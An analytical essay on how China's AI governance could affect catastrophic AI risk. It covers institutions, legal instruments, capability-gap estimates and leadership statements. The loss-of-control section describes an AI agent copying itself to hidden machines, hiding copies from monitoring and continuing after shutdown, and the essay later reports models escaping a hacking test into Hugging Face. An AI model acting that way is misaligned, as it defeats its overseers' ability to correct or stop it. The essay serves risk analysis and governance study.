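# How China's AI governance could affect the prevention of catastrophic AI risks

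## What counts as a catastrophic AI risk, and who governs AI in China?

China governs artificial intelligence through binding rules, technical standards, voluntary commitments and direction from the Communist Party. According to the policy analyst Matt Sheehan in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, officials built most of the binding rules over the past five years, largely to preserve their existing controls on online content. More recently, the same officials have begun to write about much greater dangers, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and systems that escape human control. Chinese companies also produce some of the world's most capable AI models and let anyone download many of them. The way China governs AI could therefore affect the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, in China or abroad. Specialists disagree about how much, because some think a government with unusual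 power over its companies is coming to share Western researchers' worries, while others think it is presenting censorship as safety policy.

### Catastrophic risk and its sources

A catastrophic AI risk is the chance that an AI system causes or enables very widespread harm that is hard to reverse, up to human extinction. Definitions differ widely in how much harm they require. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, set the threshold at the scale of a major natural disaster, which they take to mean at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. That threshold matches the top tier of China's own disaster relief plan. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths as an example. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*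 (2026), which researchers in Beijing wrote with contributors from Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei among others, gives no number and refers to consequences that are widespread, difficult to reverse and possibly a threat to humanity's survival. The choice of definition affects how one judges a government's record, because a country could be well prepared for an AI-enabled attack that kills two hundred people and have no preparations for one that kills millions.

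Such a catastrophe could come about through misuse, through loss of control, or through conflict and accidents between states.

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI by people to do harm, mainly through cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. For example, a small group with some laboratory training but no expert could use a capable model to get the knowledge they lack, then release a pathogen that crosses several borders before any health authority identifies it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) notes that several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

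Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. According to Bengio and colleagues, severe cases would require an AI system with abilities good enough to undermine oversight, a tendency to use them that way, and a deployment that provides the opportunity. For example, a company might put an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision) in charge of its cloud servers, when training has left the agent with a goal its makers did not intend. The agent could then copy itself to machines they do not know about, hide the copies from the monitoring software, and keep acquiring computing power after they switch off the original. Some experts find this implausible because they expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the behaviour. Others think it could end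 in human extinction.

AI could also cause a catastrophe through conflict between states, without a terrorist or a rogue system. During a crisis, an AI early-warning system could mistake a missile test for an attack, and a commander with minutes to decide could believe the warning. *Dark Speculation* (2025) lists military escalation, including the unauthorised control of nuclear arsenals, among its classes of AI catastrophe. War might also make the other dangers worse. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) hypothesises that fighting leads people to deploy poorly controllable systems where they can hardly notice or repair a failure, but rates this as the most speculative of its three hypotheses. China's civilian AI rules have the least influence over this risk. The World Internet Conference report leaves out military AI, and the Chinese armed forces follow AI through their own channel,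 separate from the ministries.

### The models and the companies that build them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest current level of capability. No fixed amount of computing power defines the frontier, so a model at the frontier this year may not be there next year. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input, are public. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* points out that the developer may still keep the training data private.

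The main Chinese developers are Alibaba (whose models are called Qwen), DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi), Zhipu, also called Z.ai (GLM), and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax also build large models.

### Who decides

In Sheehan's account, real political power in China lies with the Party rather than with the cabinet, legislature or ministries. The Party exercises that power through direct reporting lines or through Party committees inside state bodies. Sheehan warns that turf wars are hard to see from outside and that parts of his account are informed speculation. Below the Party leader, Xi Jinping, two members of the Politburo Standing Committee matter most for AI. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, chairs the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, and Ding Xuexiang chairs the Central Science and Technology Commission.

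The State Council, China's cabinet, issues major development plans, such as the 2017 national AI plan and the 2025 "AI+" initiative to spread AI through the economy. The National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass laws under Party leadership, a condition stated in Article 3 of the Congress's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023). On 6 November 2026, the Standing Committee adopted several laws, ratified the agreement on a World AI Cooperation Organization and removed the industry minister, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), which reports the government's promise to speed up a general AI law, notes that China still had none that week.

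Almost all the AI rules that companies must obey come from one level down, where the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the most important body. It leads the writing and enforcement of the binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. It also runs the filing system, under which providers submit AI services to the authorities before offering them to the Chinese public. The CAC also serves as the office of Cai Qi's commission, which puts it close to the top leadership. For most of its time as an AI regulator, it focused on politically unwelcome content. It has begun to deal with cyberattacks, psychological harm and the risks of agents only in the past two years or so.

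Other ministries also help govern AI. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, began coordinating AI policy after ChatGPT appeared. Nobody announced this role, and Sheehan could not establish how the coordination works or how well. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial uses of AI and co-signs the CAC's rules. The Ministry of Science and Technology funds major research projects and, as the office of Ding's commission, advises the leadership on where the science is heading. The Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, helps test for cyber vulnerabilities.

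Most people who know how to test AI models work at less powerful institutions. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, answers to the CAC and writes the main AI safety standards. It recently set up a working group dedicated to AI safety. CAICT, a think tank under MIIT, tests AI models. In November 2025 it reported on fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen and rated two of them high risk. According to Zhang and colleagues, one of its concerns was how often people without professional skills could get the models to write complete attack code. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory studies frontier risks and has published its own framework for managing them.

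Several of these organisations belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which a group of senior experts launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the government AI safety institutes abroad. The association does no testing itself. Its strength is its people, who include, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour; Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council; and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs.

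Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes this arrangement as an "expertise-authority gap". The CAC can keep a service off the Chinese market but developed around online content, while the laboratories that can measure whether a model helps with an attack cannot order anyone to act on the results. China has no body with a clear mandate to evaluate frontier risks, and in the think tank's view the United States has much the same problem. If a Chinese laboratory discovered that a new model was dangerous, it would have to reach someone with the power to act through a ministry or a well-connected scientist. The Asia Society expects warnings that pass through the CAC to reach the top leadership quickly, because Cai Qi sits above it. It is less clear whether the CAC would recognise an unfamiliar technical danger in time.

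### What binds a company

Chinese authorities issue many kinds of documents about AI, and their legal force varies widely, but foreign coverage often treats them all as "regulation".

| Instrument | Source | Example in AI | Force for a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Cybersecurity Law, with new AI provisions since October 2025 | Binding; overrides everything below |
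| Administrative regulation | State Council | Network data security regulation (2024) | Binding; overrides departmental rules |
| Departmental rule | CAC and ministries, often jointly | Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | Binding within narrow limits |
| Policy opinion | Ministries or higher bodies | Opinions on AI agents (May 2026) | No direct duty; a sign of rules to come |
| National standard | Committees such as TC260 | Security requirements for generative AI (2025) | Depends on whether the standard is mandatory or recommended |
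| Voluntary framework or pledge | TC260, industry alliances | AI Safety Governance Framework; company commitments of December 2024 | None in law |

The CAC works mainly through departmental rules, which have legal limits. Under Article 91 of the Legislation Law, a ministry may not add to the obligations of citizens or organisations without a basis in a law or a State Council act. A regulator would need such a basis to make a company stop training a dangerous model. On paper, the lack of a general AI law therefore restricts what the CAC can demand. Chinese AI rules have many signatories because Article 92 requires departments that share responsibility for a matter to write the rule together or ask the State Council for a regulation. Seven authorities issued the 2023 measures on generative AI, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026).

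The Legislation Law does not list policy opinions as legislation, but companies still read them closely. When the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT published joint opinions on AI agents in May 2026, the consultancy Trivium China saw them as groundwork for China's first policy framework for agents. A firm that needs the CAC's approval for its next product has good reason to adapt early.

A standard's formal rank is a poor guide to how binding it is. The Standardization Law, in AppInChina's translation, requires companies to implement mandatory standards and encourages them to adopt recommended ones. The 2025 security requirements for generative AI carry the prefix GB/T, which marks a recommended standard, so the law allows a company to ignore them. In practice it can hardly do so, because a model must pass the CAC's standards at filing before it can legally launch in China, as the China Media Project's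 *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) explains. *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds it unclear how far companies will heed the standards as they rush out new models. The total of nearly 200 key AI standards that a vice minister announced in August 2026, recorded in *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026), is therefore weak evidence of how much companies actually have to do.

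### Safety, security and *anquan*

Nearly all these documents use the word *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". English-speaking AI specialists distinguish the two. Bengio and colleagues call an AI system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, and secure if it is resilient to interference such as a cyberattack or a leak of the model. In Chinese politics, *anquan* also covers the security of the state and of Party rule.

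Translating *anquan* as "security" or "safety" can change what an English reader thinks a Chinese document is about. A white paper by CAICT says that each wave of AI has made people anxious about *anquan*, and gives examples running from Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)* (2019) translates this as "people have been very concerned about the security issues". A reader who sees only that sentence will think of hackers, or perhaps spies. "Safety" would suggest machines that harm people or escape their control, which is surely closer to the intended meaning, given the reference to Asimov. The English text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* uses both words, with "safety" in the title and "development and security" among the principles.

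The ambiguity also affects how outsiders interpret Chinese companies' safety pledges. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, pledged to "conduct safety assessments before models and services are made public" (translation by Zhang and colleagues). Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw the pledge as evidence of a surprising consensus between Chinese and Western developers. The China Media Project objected that ten of the seventeen had contributed to the 2025 standard for generative AI, in which violations of "core socialist values" come first in a list of 31 risks. Sample questions for use with the standard test whether a model treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. If "safety" is read this way, a company could keep its pledge by testing for political obedience.

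The objection is strong when applied to the standard, although the standard is not only about politics. An earlier version, in CSET's translation, also covers algorithmic bias and leaks of personal information. The objection is weaker when applied to other things Chinese officials write about *anquan*. TC260's framework uses the same word, and the risks it lists include weapons of mass destruction and the loss of human control. Whether a Chinese text on AI *anquan* concerns catastrophe or censorship depends on the risks it names and the tests it requires.

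## Why would China's rules matter if the strongest models are American?

Even if Chinese officials do mean catastrophe when they write about *anquan*, and write good rules against it, a sceptic can still doubt that the rules would change much. Dangerous capabilities appear first in the most capable models, which are built by American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and the CAC has no authority over them. By the time a Chinese company builds a system that could help someone kill a million people, an American system with the same abilities will have existed for months. On this view, Chinese rules cover a small and late part of the risk, and people who want to prevent a catastrophe should focus on the US government and American AI companies.

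American policymakers and AI leaders took comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind in AI, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), which appeared the day after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July. But such a gap is a reason to dismiss China's rules only if it keeps Chinese systems from adding much danger of their own.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

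Estimates of the gap published in 2026 range from a couple of weeks to about nine months, partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, ran DeepSeek V4 Pro through nine tests in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers only hacking skills. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from the evaluator METR on the length of tasks a model can finish, measured by how long a human would need. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures the time since a closed model, one that people can use only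 through its developer, first scored as high as today's best open-weight model on the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a testing firm.

| Estimate | What it compares | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best American models | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models | From January 2026 | 4 months on average |
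| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | Open-weight and closed models, hacking only | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | Open-weight and closed models, by task length | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

Most of these figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, rather than Chinese models with American ones. They are still a fair guide, because the best open-weight models have lately been Chinese. But they would omit a Chinese company's strongest model if the company kept it private. They also omit unreleased American models, and Raschka warns that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

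Artificial Analysis also publishes an Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests and scores models in points rather than months. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 and came fourth in October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that this put it above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Meta's Muse Wonder. By early December it trailed the top closed models by 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). So only a few American models are ahead of China's best. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on Raschka's measure, about three months further back than Kimi.

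Much of the disagreement between estimates comes from the choice of tests. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old, whereas CAISI found that it matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, CAISI measured 90% for V4 Pro and 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The gap was wider on PortBench, a private test CAISI built in which models rewrite a program in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

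CAISI fixed its list of tests before it saw the results, which limited its ability to pick tests that favor American models. This safeguard matters because CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's own figure on GPQA-Diamond to rule out a faulty set-up. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 tests, with open models eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six months behind on public ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests probably deserve more weight.

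CAISI turns its results into a single score for each model with a method from educational testing. It gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), which is one half when the two are equal. CAISI then finds the values that best fit all the results and puts them on a scale where 200 extra points triple a model's odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference makes GPT-5.5's odds roughly twelve times as good. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time, so a gap of eight months can be large in practice.

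The estimated lag also depends on how people count the months. Suppose a Chinese model scores 50 in June, and the American record was 45 in January and 55 in March. Counting from the first American model to beat the score gives a lag of three months, and counting from the last one below it gives five. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit smooth lines to both countries' scores, which would give about four. CAISI also fits trend lines. Raschka counts from the first model to match or exceed the score, which tends to give a shorter lag. A lag counted this way also grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December.

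Assessments of how the earlier Kimi K3 compares with the best American models vary widely. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had "caught up in frontier AI", and the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* put the gap at a couple of weeks. Raschka's method gives 95 days. British and American government testers found the model "significantly below" the best American models on hacking tasks. The Decoder suggests that distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers, may explain the weak hacking results. This is plausible, since a model can hardly learn from answers that another model refuses to give.

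Stanford University's AI Index made the strongest claim, calling the performance gap "effectively closed", with an American lead of only 2.7% in March (reported in Business Today, 2026). But that figure is based on ratings from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, and those votes are weak evidence of which model could hack into a power company.

As of December 2026, the strongest Chinese models seem to be three to eight months behind the strongest American ones. The gap is closer to three months on broad public tests and closer to eight on private tests and difficult hacking. It probably narrowed this year, since UK AISI had measured six to ten months for hacking through most of 2025. It could widen again, and Ahmed (2026) raises the possibility of a gap of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, citing American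 chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. Other observers never thought the gap had narrowed so much. In November, the writer Dan Wang put the American lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

### What a lag does to the danger

A lag only delays a dangerous capability. If a closed American model can carry out some attack in March and an open-weight Chinese model can do so in September, people can use the Chinese model for that attack from September onwards. China's rules would not matter only if most of the harm happened before September, or if the world used those six months to protect itself.

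The government tests of Kimi K3 show how much a lagging model can do. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), testers asked models to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models, but it completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. Nobody defended the simulated network or responded to alarms, so the result applies to small, badly protected networks, which are common.

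The comparison also overstates how useful the American models would be to an attacker. The testers switched off those models' safeguards to see their full abilities, but the public versions have safeguards. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A criminal may therefore get more help from Kimi K3, the weaker model, than from the American ones. For misuse, the important date is when people can first use a capability without supervision, which may well be when a Chinese developer releases a model that has it.

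A delay gives defenders time. The developer of the strongest model can use it to look for security holes before others have a similar model, and software companies can fix the ones it finds. The Decoder reported UK AISI's warning that a shorter delay leaves defenders less time to prepare. How much the delay helps depends on the defence. A browser maker can write a fix within days, but a hospital with old equipment may need years to install one. Nobody can stockpile a vaccine in four months against a pathogen that does not exist yet.

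Even a quick software repair can reach users too late. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* a test in which Zhipu's open-weight GLM 5.3 studied repairs to the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. It identified the security holes they closed and built working attacks on six versions, for about $1,000 each. In such a case, attackers can use the repair to find the hole, and users remain exposed until they install it.

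The sceptic has a stronger argument about loss of control. If the danger depends mainly on how capable a system is, it will appear first in an American laboratory, and Chinese rules would do nothing about it. The argument becomes stronger still if AI speeds up AI research, because the same lag in months would then mean a larger gap in capability. By Mozilla's estimate, the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means they can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can. If the length instead doubled every month (an invented figure), the same lag would mean tasks about 21 times as long, and a country four months behind might hardly matter, either as a source of danger or as a help in preventing it.

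But control also depends on how carefully people build and use a system. An unmonitored weaker model with broad access to a company's servers could escape before a closely supervised stronger one. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that an evaluation found GLM-5.2, Zhipu's earlier model, a few months behind the frontier on capability and far behind on safety. If that is typical, the danger does not end once American companies have safely passed a risky level of capability, because Chinese companies will reach the same level a few months later with fewer precautions.

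### How Chinese governance could still matter

China's rules could matter most directly by **making Chinese systems safer**. For that to happen, the systems must be capable enough to contribute to a catastrophe, the rules must cover the dangerous capability, and the rules must lead developers to do something they would not have done anyway. The last condition is easy to overlook. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced that model's ability to write working attack code before releasing its weights. This was a real precaution by a leading Chinese company, but if Moonshot took it to protect its reputation or to please foreign customers, Chinese governance was not the cause.

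**Chinese models also spread around the world**, so a safety rule in Beijing could protect people in Brazil. Alvin Wang Graylin, writing for the Asia Society after a visit to Shanghai in July 2026, found that a growing share of Chinese labs' revenue comes from abroad. But a rule about services for the Chinese public doesn't affect a user in São Paulo who downloads the weights. To matter there, the rule would have to apply to the model before its release, and its effect would have to last after other people modify the model. It is harder for them to add an ability the model lacks than to stop it from refusing requests.

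**American caution** could also change in response to China's rules. Americans who oppose strict rules often argue that the United States must not slow down while China catches up, and Wang's essay urges Americans to settle their fears about AI so that they can pull ahead. Visible restraint in China would weaken this argument. But it would make people safer only if Americans noticed the restraint and believed in it, and if fear of China were a real reason for their haste. That fear may be only part of the reason, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would still be racing one another.

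**An agreement between the two governments** could cover the American systems that Chinese rules don't. Both sides would have to want it, and each would need a way to check that the other complied. Domestic governance matters because a government can't credibly promise to limit dangerous capabilities unless it can measure them at home.

The evidence on whether China wants such an agreement is mixed. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from an American institute that works on the danger of losing control of AI, collects Chinese statements in favour of global rules, including Xi's call in July 2026 for measures to "forestall loss of control". The memo is a selection of encouraging quotations, and most of them commit China to nothing. A more concrete example is Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Graylin heard something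 different from people close to the labs and regulators. He expects proposals about loss of control to get nowhere, and thinks joint work against cyber, biological and chemical misuse has better prospects. Both accounts could be right if China's leaders have begun to worry about loss of control but the people below them have not.

Finally, **other countries could copy Chinese rules**. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of WAICO, the Chinese-led AI organisation, though Graylin notes that no major Western democracy was among them. Its work so far is about training and access to computing power. Copying would reduce catastrophic risk only if the rules dealt with dangerous capabilities rather than online speech, and if the countries had AI systems to apply them to. Few of them build frontier models, but Indonesia, for example, could require certain tests before its banks or power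 companies use a foreign model. There is little evidence that any country has copied Chinese safety rules in this way, so this looks like the weakest of the five channels.

### A sum with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the channel. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe over some period is 10%, made up of 6 percentage points from systems built outside China, 3 from Chinese systems and 1 from conflict between states. Chinese rules that removed a third of the risk from Chinese systems would lower the total risk by 1 point. An agreement between China and the United States that removed a quarter of the 7 points from the other two sources would lower it by 1.75 points.

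A sceptic would say 3 points is far too much for a country whose models are months behind, so the right-hand column lowers the Chinese part to 0.5 and keeps everything else the same.

| Percentage points (invented) | Chinese part is 3 | Chinese part is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk at the start | 10 | 7.5 |
| Saved by rules that remove a third of the Chinese part | 1 | 0.17 |
| Saved by an agreement that removes a quarter of the rest | 1.75 | 1.75 |
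| Risk left if both work | 7.25 | 5.58 |

When the Chinese part of the risk is smaller, the sceptic is right that the rules do little, as they remove only a sixth of a point. The agreement removes as much as before because it reduces risks from outside China. American caution would also reduce those risks. If Chinese restraint led American developers to take slightly more care, and that cut the 6 points from systems built elsewhere by just 3%, it would remove 0.18 points, slightly more than the rules do in the right-hand column.

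However, the table assumes that the agreement happens. If the chance of an agreement were only one in ten, its expected benefit would fall from 1.75 points to 0.175. The rules would then have a much larger benefit than the agreement in the left-hand column and about the same benefit in the right-hand one. Only part of an agreement's benefit could be credited to China, since the United States would have to sign it too.

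It is also not obvious whether the Chinese part is nearer to 3 or to 0.5. If a criminal in Europe downloaded a Chinese model and used it to shut down hospitals, the case would belong in the Chinese part, because a Chinese rule could have prevented the attack by stopping the release or removing the model's hacking skills. Counting only systems that Chinese companies run themselves would leave this case out and give a small number. The answer depends partly on the size of the lag, but also on how careful Chinese developers are and how many people use their models without supervision.

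### How governance could raise the risk

The sum assumes that rules either help or do nothing, but they could also do harm.

China's rules might create false reassurance. Graylin reports that Chinese labs generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, and that regulators still concentrate on politically sensitive content. Suppose a state power company wants an AI agent to help run the grid. Because the underlying model has passed the official checks, managers conclude that it is safe and give the agent more freedom than they would give an unchecked one, even though the checks mostly concerned what the model says about politics. No known accident has happened this way, but one could happen wherever an approval covers less than people think it does.

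Complying with rules can also take effort away from safety work. The developers Graylin met find the existing constraints burdensome and are short of computing power. A team that spends its time testing for forbidden political answers has less time to test for biological weapons risks. Several of his contacts said that labs with few resources are more likely to neglect safety. They blamed American chip controls for this, which suits Chinese interests, but the same reasoning applies to a domestic test that takes a lot of resources and doesn't measure anything dangerous.

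Concealment could be worse. If a company loses its permission to launch a product whenever it reports a dangerous result, its staff have a reason to report nothing, or to stop looking. Officials who promised their superiors that AI was under control have a similar reason to keep an accident quiet. In the invented sum, if secrecy raised the Chinese part from 3 points to 4, it would cancel the whole reduction from the rules. Secrecy could also raise the risk from systems outside China. If a Chinese agent copied itself out of a company's data centre, and engineers caught it in time but told nobody abroad, American developers working on similar agents would lose a warning they could have used, and the 6 points from systems outside China would be higher than necessary.

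## Do China's leaders take catastrophic AI risk seriously?

As far as outside specialists know, Xi Jinping first spoke publicly about losing control of AI in July 2026. A few months later, the Communist Party's main theory journal warned that AI might threaten human survival. Nobody can be sure how much of this China's leaders believe, and they have given up little so far to act on it. Thompson (2026) writes in *How China Thinks About AI* that American policy rests partly on guesses about whether they take the risk seriously, and that people who defend the policy often begin by admitting they are not experts on China.

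Some Chinese political statements carry more authority than others, which helps a little in judging how seriously leaders take AI risk. A decision of the Party's Central Committee, a body of about 200 senior officials, binds the whole system. Xi's speeches carry almost as much authority, and officials at every level study them. *Qiushi*, the Central Committee's theory journal, shows what the leadership is willing to have Party members read, although not every essay in it is policy. *Qiushi*'s website and signed columns in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, rank lower.

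### From a clause in 2024 to a speech in 2026

In July 2024, the Central Committee's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets the Party's reform agenda for years ahead, called for an oversight system for AI *anquan* (safety or security). The call takes up half a sentence in a passage on public safety, after disaster relief, food and drugs, and biosecurity, so the drafters apparently saw AI as something that could injure people. But the other half of the sentence is about cybersecurity, and neither half mentions catastrophe.

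The next important statement came at a Politburo study session in April 2025. At these sessions, the Party's two dozen or so top leaders hear from an expert, and Xi then sets out the conclusions they should draw. At this one, Xi said that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and that it had to be "safe, reliable and controllable". He asked for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies.

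"Controllable" is an old word in Chinese AI policy, and it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies makes this point in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, DigiChina's forum on Xi's 2026 speech. She finds "loss of control" (失控) more interesting because it probably refers to an AI system going wrong. She says Xi had warned of it at another Politburo session in January 2026, but while discussing future technologies in general.

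Xi applied the phrase to AI in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, delivered in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 (Xi, 2026). He said governments should "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and ensure that AI is "always under human control". He also asked them to take AI's "inherent and secondary risks" seriously. Inherent risks come from the system itself, and secondary risks come from its effects once people use it. Arcesati thinks the distinction could indicate concern about flaws in model design.

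Risk was one of the speech's four main points, alongside innovation, cultural diversity and help for developing countries. In the paragraph on human control, Xi also complained about "overstretching the national security concept", a phrase Chinese officials use against American export controls. Still, Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, notes that leaders' remarks on AI used to put safety last or mention it only out of duty. Nine days before the Shanghai speech, Xi had told a national science conference that AI's "double-edged sword" effect was increasingly apparent.

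### What the Party press made of it

In July 2026, the Party's own writers mostly wrote about topics other than runaway AI. If the leadership had settled on a fear of it, these writers would probably have repeated that fear immediately.

The day before the speech, *Qiushi* published *Let Technology Always Remain a Human Tool* (Wen Ping, 2026). Wen worries that people will surrender their judgement to algorithms, and that AI will come to decide who gets information, resources and opportunities while the public can neither understand nor challenge it. This would be a kind of loss of human control, but it would happen slowly and with people's consent, and the essay does not describe AI resisting humans. Two days after the speech, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website explained what Xi had meant by an AI that runs both fast and steadily. The dangers it listed were biased algorithms, information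 bubbles and misuse of data.

Then OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from an isolated hacking test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 24 July *Qiushi*'s website published *Who Should Take the Blame for a Possible Loss of AI Control?* (Zhong Yan, 2026). Zhong retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips because nobody gave it another goal. He cites the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI escapes control completely, presents the sceptic Yann LeCun's view, and concludes that more and more people see the risk as real. Five days earlier the same website had not mentioned this risk. The incident in America seems to have influenced what these writers discussed more than Xi's speech did.

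The state security minister, Chen Yixin, who heads the foreign intelligence service, warned about a different danger, an adversary's use of AI. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chen wrote on 13 September that two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. His warning is probably the easiest of these statements to believe, since a state has obvious reasons to fear an attack on its power grid. But it is little evidence of whether he worries about Chinese models.

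On 16 November, *Qiushi* published *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* (Qing Yuan, 2026), an essay that says frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and might even threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

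There are several reasons not to read too much into the warning. Some Chinese readers take the term translated as "explosion" (智能爆发) more loosely, as a burst of intelligence that need not involve AI rapidly improving itself. The byline gives no post or institution, so the view may be the journal's own. The warning is a single sentence, and it follows others on deepfakes, AI-run attacks on city water and electricity systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan doesn't ask anyone to slow down, and wants countries to start cooperating in "low-sensitivity" fields such as weather warnings and disaster relief. But *Qiushi*'s website reprinted the passage eleven days later, including the mention of survival. Editors at a Party journal are unlikely to have done that if their superiors had objected.

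### "Medium-low priority"

The best evidence that loss of control ranked low comes from a November 2025 report on AI safety by CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, summarised the report in its newsletter, AI Safety in China. CAICT proposed ranking risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity, which is roughly how far the technology behind the risk has developed.

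| Priority | Kind of risk | Severity | Likelihood | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Risks already visible in current systems (no examples given) | High | High | Already in use |
| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in some industries | Relatively low | High | High |
| Medium-low | Self-awareness and loss of control in human-level AI | Very high | Low in the near term | Low |
| Low | For example, uses of AI still at the proof-of-concept stage | Not stated | Not stated | Low |

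CAICT ranked loss of human control below a chatbot leaking customer data. This may seem strange to anyone who ranks risks by multiplying severity by likelihood. Suppose a data leak has a 90% chance of happening and does 1 unit of harm, while loss of control has a 0.1% chance and does 100,000 units. The expected harm is 0.9 units from the leak and 100 from loss of control. These numbers are invented, and CAICT could fairly answer that nobody knows the real ones. A ministry that always ranked risks this way would spend its budget on the disasters described in the most frightening terms.

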